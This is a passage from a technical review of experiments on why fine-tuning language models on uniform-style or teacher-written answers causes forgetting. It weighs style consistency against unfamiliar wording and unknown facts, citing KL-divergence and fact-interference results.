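| Llama-2-13B, rewritten | 26.61% | 3.77% |
| Llama-2-13B, direct | 26.42% | 6.22% |

Poor quality can cancel the benefit. When GPT-4 graded 100 answers from each set for correctness, Llama-2-13B's direct coding answers averaged 1.70 and the human answers 3.70. The student trained on the Llama-2-13B answers did slightly worse than the one trained on human answers. But the content had to be very bad for this to happen. Llama-2-70B's direct coding answers averaged only 2.71 for correctness, and the student trained on them still did more than 4 points better than the one trained on human answers.

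The coding results are stronger evidence than the win rates, because a program has to run whatever its style. The judge for the general questions was a chat model and may favor answers that sound like a chat model's. Llama-2-13B's direct answers to those questions were also rated less correct than the human answers (3.48 against 4.14), yet training on them more than tripled the student's win rate.

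### Whether consistency caused the gains

Answers from one chat model are more alike than answers from many people, but they can also be easier for the student model to predict. Before fine-tuning, the student, Llama-3-8B, had an average perplexity of 4.42 on the human answers to the LIMA questions, 4.02 on the rewritten answers and 2.51 on the direct answers. The advantage of the direct answers could therefore come from their predictability as easily as from their consistency.

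A larger version of the coding experiment makes consistency look less important. Li and colleagues repeated it on all 10,000 questions, without the perplexity filter. Rewriting by GPT-3.5-turbo again made the answers far more uniform, while their correctness stayed about the same. The standard deviation of the type-token ratio fell from 22.27 to 7.95 points, and that of perplexity fell from 1.41 to 0.31. But Pass@1 was almost identical, at 31.65% after training on the human answers and 31.66% after training on the rewritten ones. Pass@10, which allows ten attempts at each problem, rose from 46.63% to 48.82%.

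The direct answers were barely more uniform than the rewritten ones, with standard deviations of 7.75 and 0.28, but they raised Pass@1 to 35.11%. Most of that gain must come from something other than measured uniformity. The obvious candidate is content, since the direct answers contain the chat model's own solutions, while the rewritten ones contain solutions written by people.

The change closest to pure style gave a clear gain with 944 examples and almost none with 10,000. Neither result fits the idea that a shared style stops a student from learning anything else. But CodeLlama could already write programs, and the training answers may have done more to bring out that ability than to teach it anything. An experiment would have to test new facts to show whether uniform answers hinder learning them.

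Li and colleagues also built a ranking model that selects good, stylistically consistent answers from a mixed dataset. They used it to rank 20,000 human-written coding answers. CodeLlama reached an average Pass@1 of 29.9% when trained on the top eighth, compared with 28.1% on a random eighth and 27.2% on an eighth drawn from many clusters of dissimilar examples. With half the data, the consistent and deliberately diverse selections gave almost equal results, at 31.7% and 31.6%. The ranking model also gives higher scores to correct and helpful answers, so its advantage in the smaller sample may not be due to style.

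### What the students could already do

The study contains one rough comparison with an untuned model. CodeLlama-7B solves 29.98% of the Python problems in HumanEval without fine-tuning, according to a public leaderboard. It solved 23.45% after training on the 944 human answers, 28.58% after training on GPT-3.5-turbo's rewritten answers, and 33.00% after training on GPT-3.5-turbo's direct answers.

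If these scores are comparable, training on the human answers, which were the most varied, did the most damage to an ability the model already had. Li and colleagues blame the small dataset for the low score, but all three datasets were the same size, so size alone can't explain why only the human answers led to such a low score. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the leaderboard may have used different prompts or settings, which can easily change a HumanEval score by a few points.

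The evidence on factual knowledge is harder to interpret. OLMo-7B scored 38.60% on MMLU after training on a full mixture of 320,000 examples, but only 25% to 26%, about the same as guessing, after training on subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 that the ranking model had chosen. In contrast, Llama-3-8B trained on synthetic data scored 40.04% with the full set of 10,000 examples and 54.60% with the 2,500 that the ranking model had chosen.

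The study gives no MMLU scores for the untuned models, so these figures don't show how much either student lost, or whether a student forgot facts while getting better at coding. The size of the dataset also changed along with its consistency. The researchers scored MMLU by matching the text of the model's answer, so some low scores may reflect the answer's format.

### Uniform question-answer pairs in pretraining

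In another experiment, uniform data both helped and harmed the same small model. Researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, then continued its pretraining on 300 billion more. Question-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written from web pages, books and other texts made up 2% of the additional tokens. The pairs followed a regular pattern, and words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" produced peaks in the token frequencies.

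After the extra training, the model's perplexities on samples from two instruction datasets shifted and became less spread out, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the pattern of the pairs. Its MMLU score still rose from 38.1% to 47.3%, and its average on six tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose from 25.5% to 32.7%. In a shorter control run, training on ordinary text alone raised these scores less than the mixture did.

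After the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same instructions, the one with the extra training kept its advantage on MMLU (49.1% against 41.6%) but followed instructions less well. It scored 24.0% on the stricter measure of FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, compared with 27.6% for the original model. The difference was tiny on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, where it scored 5.39 and the original scored 5.45.

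To repair this, the researchers trained the model to "unlearn" the pattern, using a loss with three parts:

L = 0.01 × L(forget) + L(replay) + L(KL)

The forgetting part adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each token of the question-answer pairs, where p is the model's probability for that token. This is about 4.6 when p is 0.99 and almost zero when p is 0.01, so the term has little effect once the token's probability is low. The replay part trains on ordinary text that was already in the model's training data. The last part limits the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on that text have moved from the original ones.

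After a billion tokens of this, followed by the same instruction tuning, the FollowBench score recovered to 27.9% and MT-Bench rose to 5.85. The average benchmark score before instruction tuning hardly changed, at 32.3%, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 16.6% to 11.5%. A further 300 billion tokens of ordinary text brought FollowBench back only to 25.2%. The form of the forgetting loss mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead reversed the usual training step, a method that puts no limit on the loss, the benchmark average fell to 19.8%.

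The rise in MMLU counts against the idea that uniform data must erode knowledge, but it doesn't rule out some loss. The pairs contained facts and gave the model practice at answering questions, and either could have hidden the forgetting of other facts. The repair also doesn't prove that the style was at fault. The forgetting loss penalized every token of the pairs, including the factual ones, and the MT-Bench score ended well above its original level, so the procedure did more than undo damage. The researchers did not train a model on the same pairs in varied styles. They saw a similar fall in FollowBench, from 27.3% to 25.1%, after adding mathematics solutions written by several models, so the fall doesn't seem to depend on the data having a single author.

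### One requested style at a time

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) kept the underlying requests fixed and varied the style they asked for. They took 1,000 Alpaca instructions, such as one to explain the role of analytics in marketing, and made versions of each that asked for a list, asked for a poem, or stated no style. GPT-4o answered every version, and the researchers fully fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each style. GPT-4o then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions with its own.

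Quality rose on questions that asked for the style a student had trained on and generally fell on other questions. Adding examples with no stated style to the training data reduced the gain. Results were similar whether the request for a list or a poem came at the beginning or the end of the instruction.

The general fall seems to result from uniform style, but the content changed too, because a poem about marketing analytics doesn't contain the same facts as a list. A student model might also lose comparisons on list questions simply because it now answers them in verse.

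With 10,000 examples per style, Xiao and colleagues found no such general fall for the two styles they tested most broadly. Training on requests for news stories raised the win rate by 7.4 points on ordinary questions and by an average of 5.6 points across six styles. Training on requests for legal documents raised it by 1.0 and 3.8 points respectively, and most of the 3.8-point average came from a 19.7-point gain on legal requests themselves. Training on ordinary instructions rephrased as requests for code barely changed programming ability, with HumanEval scores of 72.6% before and 73.1% after. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in one narrow style therefore need not damage an ability that the examples don't exercise.

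### Several answer formats for one task

In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether variety protects earlier learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight tasks about images, one after another. Each task originally had its own answer format, such as an option letter, a single word or the coordinates of a box in the image. For comparison, they converted 20% of each task's examples into four other formats, in equal parts, and kept the total number of examples the same. For a task with short answers, the four formats were yes-or-no questions, multiple choice, brief explanations and detailed explanations.

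With LoRA, the average accuracy over all eight tasks at the end of training rose from 41.6% to 47.9%. The average drop in accuracy on a task, from when the model learned it to the end of training, shrank from 28.6 to 20.3 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to a reduction in what they call "superficial forgetting". A model that had just trained on one-word answers would answer a multiple-choice question with the text of an option instead of its letter, and be marked wrong. One that had just trained on locating objects might answer any question with coordinates. Both are examples of format specialization, in which a model uses its training format where it doesn't fit. Training on several formats directly reduces it. The scores required exact matches, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from preserving knowledge that would otherwise have been lost.

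More variety also brought little further benefit. Final accuracy was 46.9% whether the researchers converted a tenth of the examples or four fifths. The average loss was smallest with four fifths converted, at 17.1 points, but the model had initially learned each task less well, so it had less accuracy to lose.

### One sentence or 24 examples

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) came the closest to a direct test on factual recall in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the training data for each fact repeated a single statement in two formats. In the other, the data consisted of 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with ordinary metals.

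After the twentieth fact, the researchers asked the model new questions about the first nineteen, without giving it any text to consult. The model answered 1% of them correctly if it had learned from repeated statements and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing repeated or varied data separately for each stage. This showed which data affected how well the model retained the first fact. The table gives the model's final accuracy on that fact.

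| Data for the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied data for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Varied data for the original fact made no clear difference. As the common explanation would predict, monotonous new data did far more harm to existing knowledge than varied new data.

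It is less clear that monotonous style did the harm, because a student that trains repeatedly on one sentence sees the same content as well as the same wording. In the averaging argument, repeated content adds up in the gradient just as a shared style does. The errors are also evidence that content mattered, since 69% of the wrong answers about facts the model could no longer use at all contained material from a fact it had learned later. A typical fine-tuning dataset instead contains thousands of different facts in the same style.

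O'Neill and colleagues also point out that 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Varied questions alone did not prevent forgetting either. In another condition, a copy of the model that was given the new fact answered the same 24 varied prompts, and the student learned to match the copy's predictions but retained only 13% of the earlier facts.

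The "old" facts in this experiment were invented and only recently learned, and most contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Facts that appeared hundreds of times in pretraining may be much harder to erase, or may depend on different weights. Training on varied examples did not preserve the model's general abilities. After twenty facts, its average score on a short test of mathematics, MMLU questions and formatting had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

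### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains two copies of a small model on the same set of answers, rewritten in a single style for one copy and in many styles for the other, and then tests each copy's closed-book recall of facts the model knew before fine-tuning. The experiment would cost little to run but would have to avoid the problems described above.

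The result for any single style would depend on how close that style is to the student's own, so a fair design would use several styles, say five. Five copies of the student would each train on the whole dataset in one of the styles, and a sixth would train on a mixture with a fifth of the answers in each style. The mixture would be about as familiar to the student as the five single-style datasets are on average. If uniformity itself causes forgetting, the five copies should on average forget more than the sixth.

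A single model should write all the versions from the same source answers, because mixing answers from different teachers would change the facts as well as the style. The versions should also match in length and number of claims. Researchers should measure how much fine-tuning changes the weights but not force the change to be equal across versions, since larger changes may be how a uniform style causes forgetting.

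Most of the materials for these experiments already exist. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses a suitable test for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Of 1,106 facts that the model gets right before fine-tuning, such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship, the test keeps the 422 whose answers do not appear in the question. The study's new facts are about invented people, and each comes in 15 phrasings, 12 of them for training. Training on one phrasing instead of twelve would be a quick first experiment, though it would vary only the wording of a sentence. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides fictional material in a range of styles modelled on web pages, which is closer to a real difference in style.

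The training facts should be ones the student already knows, so that new information can't cause any loss. Kaplan and colleagues sort facts by whether the model already knows them, and discard those it knows only partly.

The effect may also be small. The model in the Alpaca example at the beginning lost 2.5 points of factual accuracy in total. With 422 questions and a score near 90%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a single pair of runs could easily miss a difference of that size. Researchers would need several runs of each condition and preferably a few thousand questions. Each question should appear both with and without answer options.

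## Experiments on two rival causes, an unfamiliar teacher and unknown facts

When one larger model writes all the answers in a dataset, the answers share a style. They also differ from what the student model would have written, and they usually contain facts it doesn't know. Either of these could damage the student even if the answers varied widely in style, and researchers have tested both more directly than they have tested uniformity.

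### Students that lost mathematics but kept their MMLU scores

In experiments from May 2026, researchers used LoRA to fine-tune student models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on other models' answers to the Alpaca instructions. The smallest student had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tried many pairs of student and teacher. Each student then answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions), MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

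The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, although the loss varied greatly from pair to pair. Within MATH-500, the losses were larger on harder problems. Removing Alpaca's few simple mathematics questions made no difference, so the students had not simply copied bad mathematics from their teachers.

The researchers considered four explanations, one of which was that the students were imitating weaker models. Weaker teachers tended to do more harm, but that pattern came mostly from the Llama models, and the fitted trend predicted substantial losses even when teacher and student were equally good. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

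Another possible cause was that surprising text changes the weights erratically. If so, answers with a higher perplexity for the student should do more damage, but the correlation between perplexity and damage was weak. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

A third possibility was that training on foreign text acts like random noise in the weights, which should make the student worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of their own answers and the teacher's, with a system prompt that labelled the students' answers "mode A" and the teacher's "mode B". The students later did badly on mathematics in mode B but as well as before in mode A, whereas random noise would have hurt both. But half of the training data came from the student, which may have protected mode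 A, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary training on a teacher's answers leaves the original ability equally intact.

The researchers favoured the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a way of reasoning it uses poorly. For example, Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX with Markdown formatting, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses this style in chat.

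### Tests of the unfamiliar-reasoning explanation

If the student has only picked up an awkward way of working, prompting it to return to its old way should help. The researchers gave a Qwen student trained on Llama answers the opening of a solution by the original Qwen, and let it continue. Its accuracy rose as the openings got longer. That could happen because a longer opening contains more of the solution, so they gave the same openings to Llama models as a control. The Qwen student's accuracy rose much faster than theirs.

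A little further training had a similar effect. The researchers trained each damaged student on general chat answers it had written before training on the teacher's output. This usually restored its mathematical ability quickly, though the answers had nothing to do with mathematics and so small a set could hardly have taught olympiad problem-solving from scratch. Full fine-tuning gave the same result for Qwen students, but Llama-70B recovered only partly, and its losses also appeared in both modes of the two-mode test.

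Other results point the same way less strongly:

- Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B lost less when the researchers trained them with their reasoning mode off and tested them with it on, so that the teacher's style never reached the reasoning itself.
- Showing the student examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, and leaving them out at test time, reduced the damage in Qwen-235B and DeepSeek. It did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Examples by a different model never helped.
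- With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen-30B came closer to the original model's success rate but did not reach it.

In a control from the same experiments, the researchers told each student to answer like a pirate, then trained it on those answers without the instruction. These answers were about as uniform in tone as a dataset can be, and far from the student's usual tone. Yet the students lost little or nothing except on IFEval, which directly penalizes some features of pirate talk.

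This result counts against the common explanation, since a strong shared style did not by itself cause a general decline. The evidence is not quite decisive, because the pirate data may have changed the wording of the student's answers without changing how it reasons through a problem. The experiment also had no comparison with the same data written in many styles.

These experiments offer little support for a claim about knowledge in particular. MMLU, the only benchmark that depends heavily on stored facts, was one of the two on which scores mostly held up. The student's olympiad scores fell mainly because it had become worse at long derivations, though a developer might mistake this for a loss of knowledge. But MMLU could miss a loss of knowledge. It includes the answer options, and with 200 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is almost 3 points, so a loss of 2.5 points, as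 in the Alpaca example, could easily go unnoticed. The researchers did not test closed-book recall.

### Learning from familiar and unfamiliar answers

Two other studies tested whether student models learn more from answers that resemble their own. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on sets of 1,000 examples. They had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its answer, and sorted the versions into two sets, one with low perplexity for the student and one with high perplexity. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra problems after training on the low-perplexity set and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity set. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 60.0% and 54.7%. GPT-4 wrote both sets and the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning, so this is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar wording hinders learning,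 although the high-perplexity paraphrases may also have been less clear.

Ren and colleagues also tested each student on tasks it had not trained on. Before training, Mistral solved 41.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems and Llama-2 solved 35.0%. They then trained both on common-sense questions, using either the human explanations that came with the dataset or explanations by GPT-4:

| Training answers on common-sense questions | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama-2-13B, mathematics |
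|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 35.0% |
| Human | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4, own style | 46.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, expanding the human answers | 48.7% | 13.5% |

The human explanations, which were probably the most varied, did severe damage and GPT-4's did none, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. Having one model write everything isn't enough to prevent the damage, because GPT-4's expanded versions of the human answers harmed Llama-2 as much as the originals did (last row). It is unclear why the same data helped Mistral.

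Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, ran a larger comparison. Their student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted 100,000 problems eight times each, and they kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then made three more datasets for the same problems. In the first, GPT-5.2 corrected the student's solutions. In the second, GPT-5.2 wrote its own, and the third used the solutions that came with the problems. A separate model scored the quality of each dataset.

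In the table, accuracy is the average over five mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) is a variant of SFT that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student assigns to that token.

| Training solutions | Quality score | Perplexity | Accuracy, DFT | Accuracy, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06% | 22.74% |
| Corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06% | 19.60% |
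| Supplied with the problems | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28% | 16.72% |
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02% | 23.26% |

With DFT, accuracy falls as quality and perplexity rise, which is the paradox in the paper's title. This doesn't happen with ordinary SFT, where GPT-5.2's own solutions gave the best result. DFT is also a questionable way to test familiarity, because it makes the student learn less from unfamiliar text. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of its normal weight. Even with DFT, the advantage of the student's own solutions over the corrected ones ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the learning rate and batch size.

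A follow-up test is more convincing. The first corrections had replaced the student's loose, spaced-out notation with denser notation, so Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.2 correct the solutions again while imitating the student's style. Accuracy with DFT rose from 34.06% to 38.21%. A judge model rated the new corrections as keeping slightly less of the original reasoning than the first, so the gain probably came from the style. When a larger Qwen model made the corrections in the student's style, accuracy reached 39.12%.

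Perplexity explains little of this gain, since the two sets of GPT-5.2 corrections had perplexities of 1.85 and 1.78. The number lists in the off-model experiments had high perplexity but did little harm. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues that perplexity is a poor measure of familiarity and proposes a measure based on how closely an answer follows the student's own style and reasoning patterns.

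These results concern what the student learns. Except for the tests on untrained tasks by Ren and colleagues, they don't measure what it forgets.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Besides the small network that learned digits and clothing, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU. They trained dozens of models with different settings. Both SFT and reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but SFT lowered scores on the unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning caused almost no loss.

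The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the tuned model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) × log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

The sum is over possible answers y, and the result is averaged over prompts x. It is zero if the two models behave identically. A curve based on this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it, and changes in internal activations accounted for about 55%.

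Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current answers and penalizes wrong ones. To test which difference affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tried one method that trains only on the model's own correct answers and another that uses a fixed set of right and wrong answers from outside the model. The first retained old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, and the second forgot about as much as SFT, which points to the source of the answers as the cause.

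Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to where it started, because the training target is the nearest distribution that is always correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, this target distribution, π, drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Its distance from the original distribution, π₀, is KL(π ‖ π₀) = −log p, or 0.51 if p is 0.6. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends up at the nearest solution the model can represent.

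The same formula can compare styles. A student that already uses a certain style half of the time moves by −log 0.5, or 0.69, if it learns to use it always. If it uses the style once in a thousand answers, it moves by 6.9. Now suppose the training answers come equally from 25 foreign styles, each of which the student uses once in a thousand answers. Together they make up 2.5% of what it would write, so the distance is 3.7. Variety reduces the distance here, but a uniform, familiar style is still much closer than a varied, foreign one. (This is the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the best predictor. In the small network it predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation.)

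### When a model's own answers still cause forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* shows that training on answers the student wrote isn't enough to prevent forgetting. It compares three kinds of training on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: SFT on correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B, SFT on correct answers the student wrote before training, and reinforcement learning. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one being trained, including mathematics and two safety tests.

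| Student | Training task | SFT, teacher's answers | SFT, own answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

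In three of the six cases, training on the student's own answers caused slightly more forgetting than training on the teacher's. A larger KL divergence didn't always come with more forgetting, either. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU, its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence than the teacher's (39.3 against 48.4) but more forgetting. Across all the runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, much weaker than in the digits network.

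The student did much better when it wrote new answers before each pass through the data, reaching about the same accuracy on the new task as with the teacher's answers, with mild forgetting or none. A fixed set of answers matches what the student would write only at the start. As the student changes, further passes keep pulling it towards the old answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a smaller difference of the same kind. The model scored one point lower on other benchmarks after SFT on a fixed set of its own successful answers than after training on answers it generated along the way.

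The range of tasks may partly explain why these losses were large while the pirate data did no harm. The pirate answers covered the full range of Alpaca instructions, while each student in *Retaining by Doing* was trained on a single kind of task. The learning rate for the two small models was also high, and a rate ten times lower reduced both forgetting and the gain on the new task. Evidently, a narrow range of tasks and a high learning rate can cause a lot of forgetting even without a foreign style.

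### Tokens the model confidently rejects

The similarity of training answers to the student's own may matter because of a small fraction of tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ordinary training answers with answers the model had written itself. In its own answers, the model either gave the next token a high probability or spread the probability over several tokens. The ordinary answers also contained many tokens to which the model gave a low probability while giving a different token nearly all of it. Leaving these "confident conflicts" out of the loss nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities.

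The gradient given at the start of this report suggests why. If the model gives the training token a probability of 0.01 and some other token 0.95, the update pushes that other token down strongly. If the model is unsure and gives no token more than 0.05, the update raises the training token just as strongly but spreads the downward push over many tokens. Training therefore works against something the model had firmly learned only in the first case.

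Rewriting the training answers can remove many such conflicts. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite expert answers in a form close to the student's own output. The student had a lower loss from the first step and forgot less. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found, mostly in very small models, that training on self-generated data alongside the new data can also limit the drift.

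A confident conflict can come from style, as when the student model assigns a high probability to "To" and the teacher's text has "Certainly" instead. It can also come from content, as when the student assigns a high probability to a town being in Italy and the training answer places it in Greece. Masking every such token therefore doesn't show whether the style conflicts or the content conflicts cause the harm. To test the effect of content separately, researchers have to keep the style fixed and change only the facts.

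### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. Their model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. To find out which answers it knew, they put each question to it in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

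| Category | Rule | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is correct in all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | It is correct in some of the prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | It is never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the model on questions not used in training. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had learned all the facts, the unknown ones had lowered accuracy considerably.

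A simple formula described the pattern well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / N) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / N)

Here N is the size of the training set and accuracy is in percent. If half of the facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it also learns the unknown half, its predicted score falls to 36.4%.

The clearest evidence about forgetting comes from models that trained on a single category. This table shows their accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the training data:

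| Category in training | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

All four training sets had the same size, the same kinds of questions and the same style of answer, which was a name or a short phrase. After fifty passes over the data, the model kept almost all of its well-established knowledge if the training facts were familiar, but lost more than two fifths of it if they were not. Uniform style can't explain that difference. But such short answers have little style to learn, so the result doesn't rule out harm from long answers with a strong shared style.

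The damage spread to other kinds of question. Learning unknown locations, for example, also made the model worse at questions about founders. The effect was smaller, with a fitted penalty for unknown facts of 3.0 on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, compared with 8.3 on the kinds that were included. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible explanation from earlier research, which found that after a model learns new facts, the names in their answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

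Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was then 61.8%, and it did not change with longer training. But at the best stopping point the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it correctly answered about 36% of all questions, compared with 43% for the model trained in the usual way. In learning not to guess, it had also learned to withhold some answers that would have been right.

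### New facts that interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues treat these errors as forgetting. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, as the model learned the format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy ended at 95.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ended at 85% to 86% with the unknown facts and 95% to 97% without them.

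They then tested three possible causes. If training on unknown facts teaches the model to guess, any new facts should do similar harm. If the model is running out of capacity, harm should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, harm should depend on how similar the two sets are.

To tell these possible causes apart, the researchers taught the model invented places and the countries they are in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real facts by 39 points from its peak, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4 points. Neither a habit of guessing nor a lack of room explains why the codes were almost harmless.

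Mixing codes into the names gave intermediate results. The researchers measured how closely the untuned model's internal representations of the invented places resembled those of real cities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the losses followed this similarity:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
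| Names with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Every dataset in this test used the same question format and the same set of countries as answers. All four losses include any harm from the shared format, so that harm was at most about 2 points, unless the codes somehow protected the model from it.

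Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. In the first pass, the model's representations of held-out places shifted by about 5%, whether it was learning random codes or name-like places. The shift then stayed at about 5% with random codes but grew to 11% with name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the first 5% to learning the format. A shared format can therefore change a model's internal representations of old facts with little effect on its answers.

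They explain the interference with a simple model of memory, in which each fact links a representation of its subject, k, to an output direction for its answer, u. A training step on a new fact with subject j and answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

η × (uᵧ · (uₐ − ū)) × (kⱼ · kₕ)

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar representations. The code has much less overlap with Milan, so the same lesson barely affects it.

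The model forgets an old fact when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The disturbance from many new facts grows with the square root of their number and in proportion to their typical overlap with the old fact, so a hundred times as many new facts disturb the old fact about ten times as much. A fact survives longer if its right answer began with a large lead over the wrong ones. That fits the results for partly known facts, where accuracy fell from 64% to 43%.

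### Two ways to reduce the interference

If learning new facts causes the damage, a developer who doesn't need those facts can prevent the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and froze the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned the format and kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out facts, but learned only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers caused almost the same loss of knowledge as training the whole model.

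Their other method, self-distillation, allows the model to learn. They first trained it for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained on all the facts with an added penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the copy's. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights instead did not work, because a penalty strong enough to protect old facts also stopped the model from learning new ones.

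Both methods also helped with the Alpaca data. Accuracy on held-out facts was 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after attention-only training, compared with 79.5% after standard SFT and 82.0% before any training. These results don't prove that new facts caused the loss with Alpaca, because both methods limit many kinds of change, including changes of style, and Kaplan and colleagues did not train on a version of Alpaca without the unknown facts.

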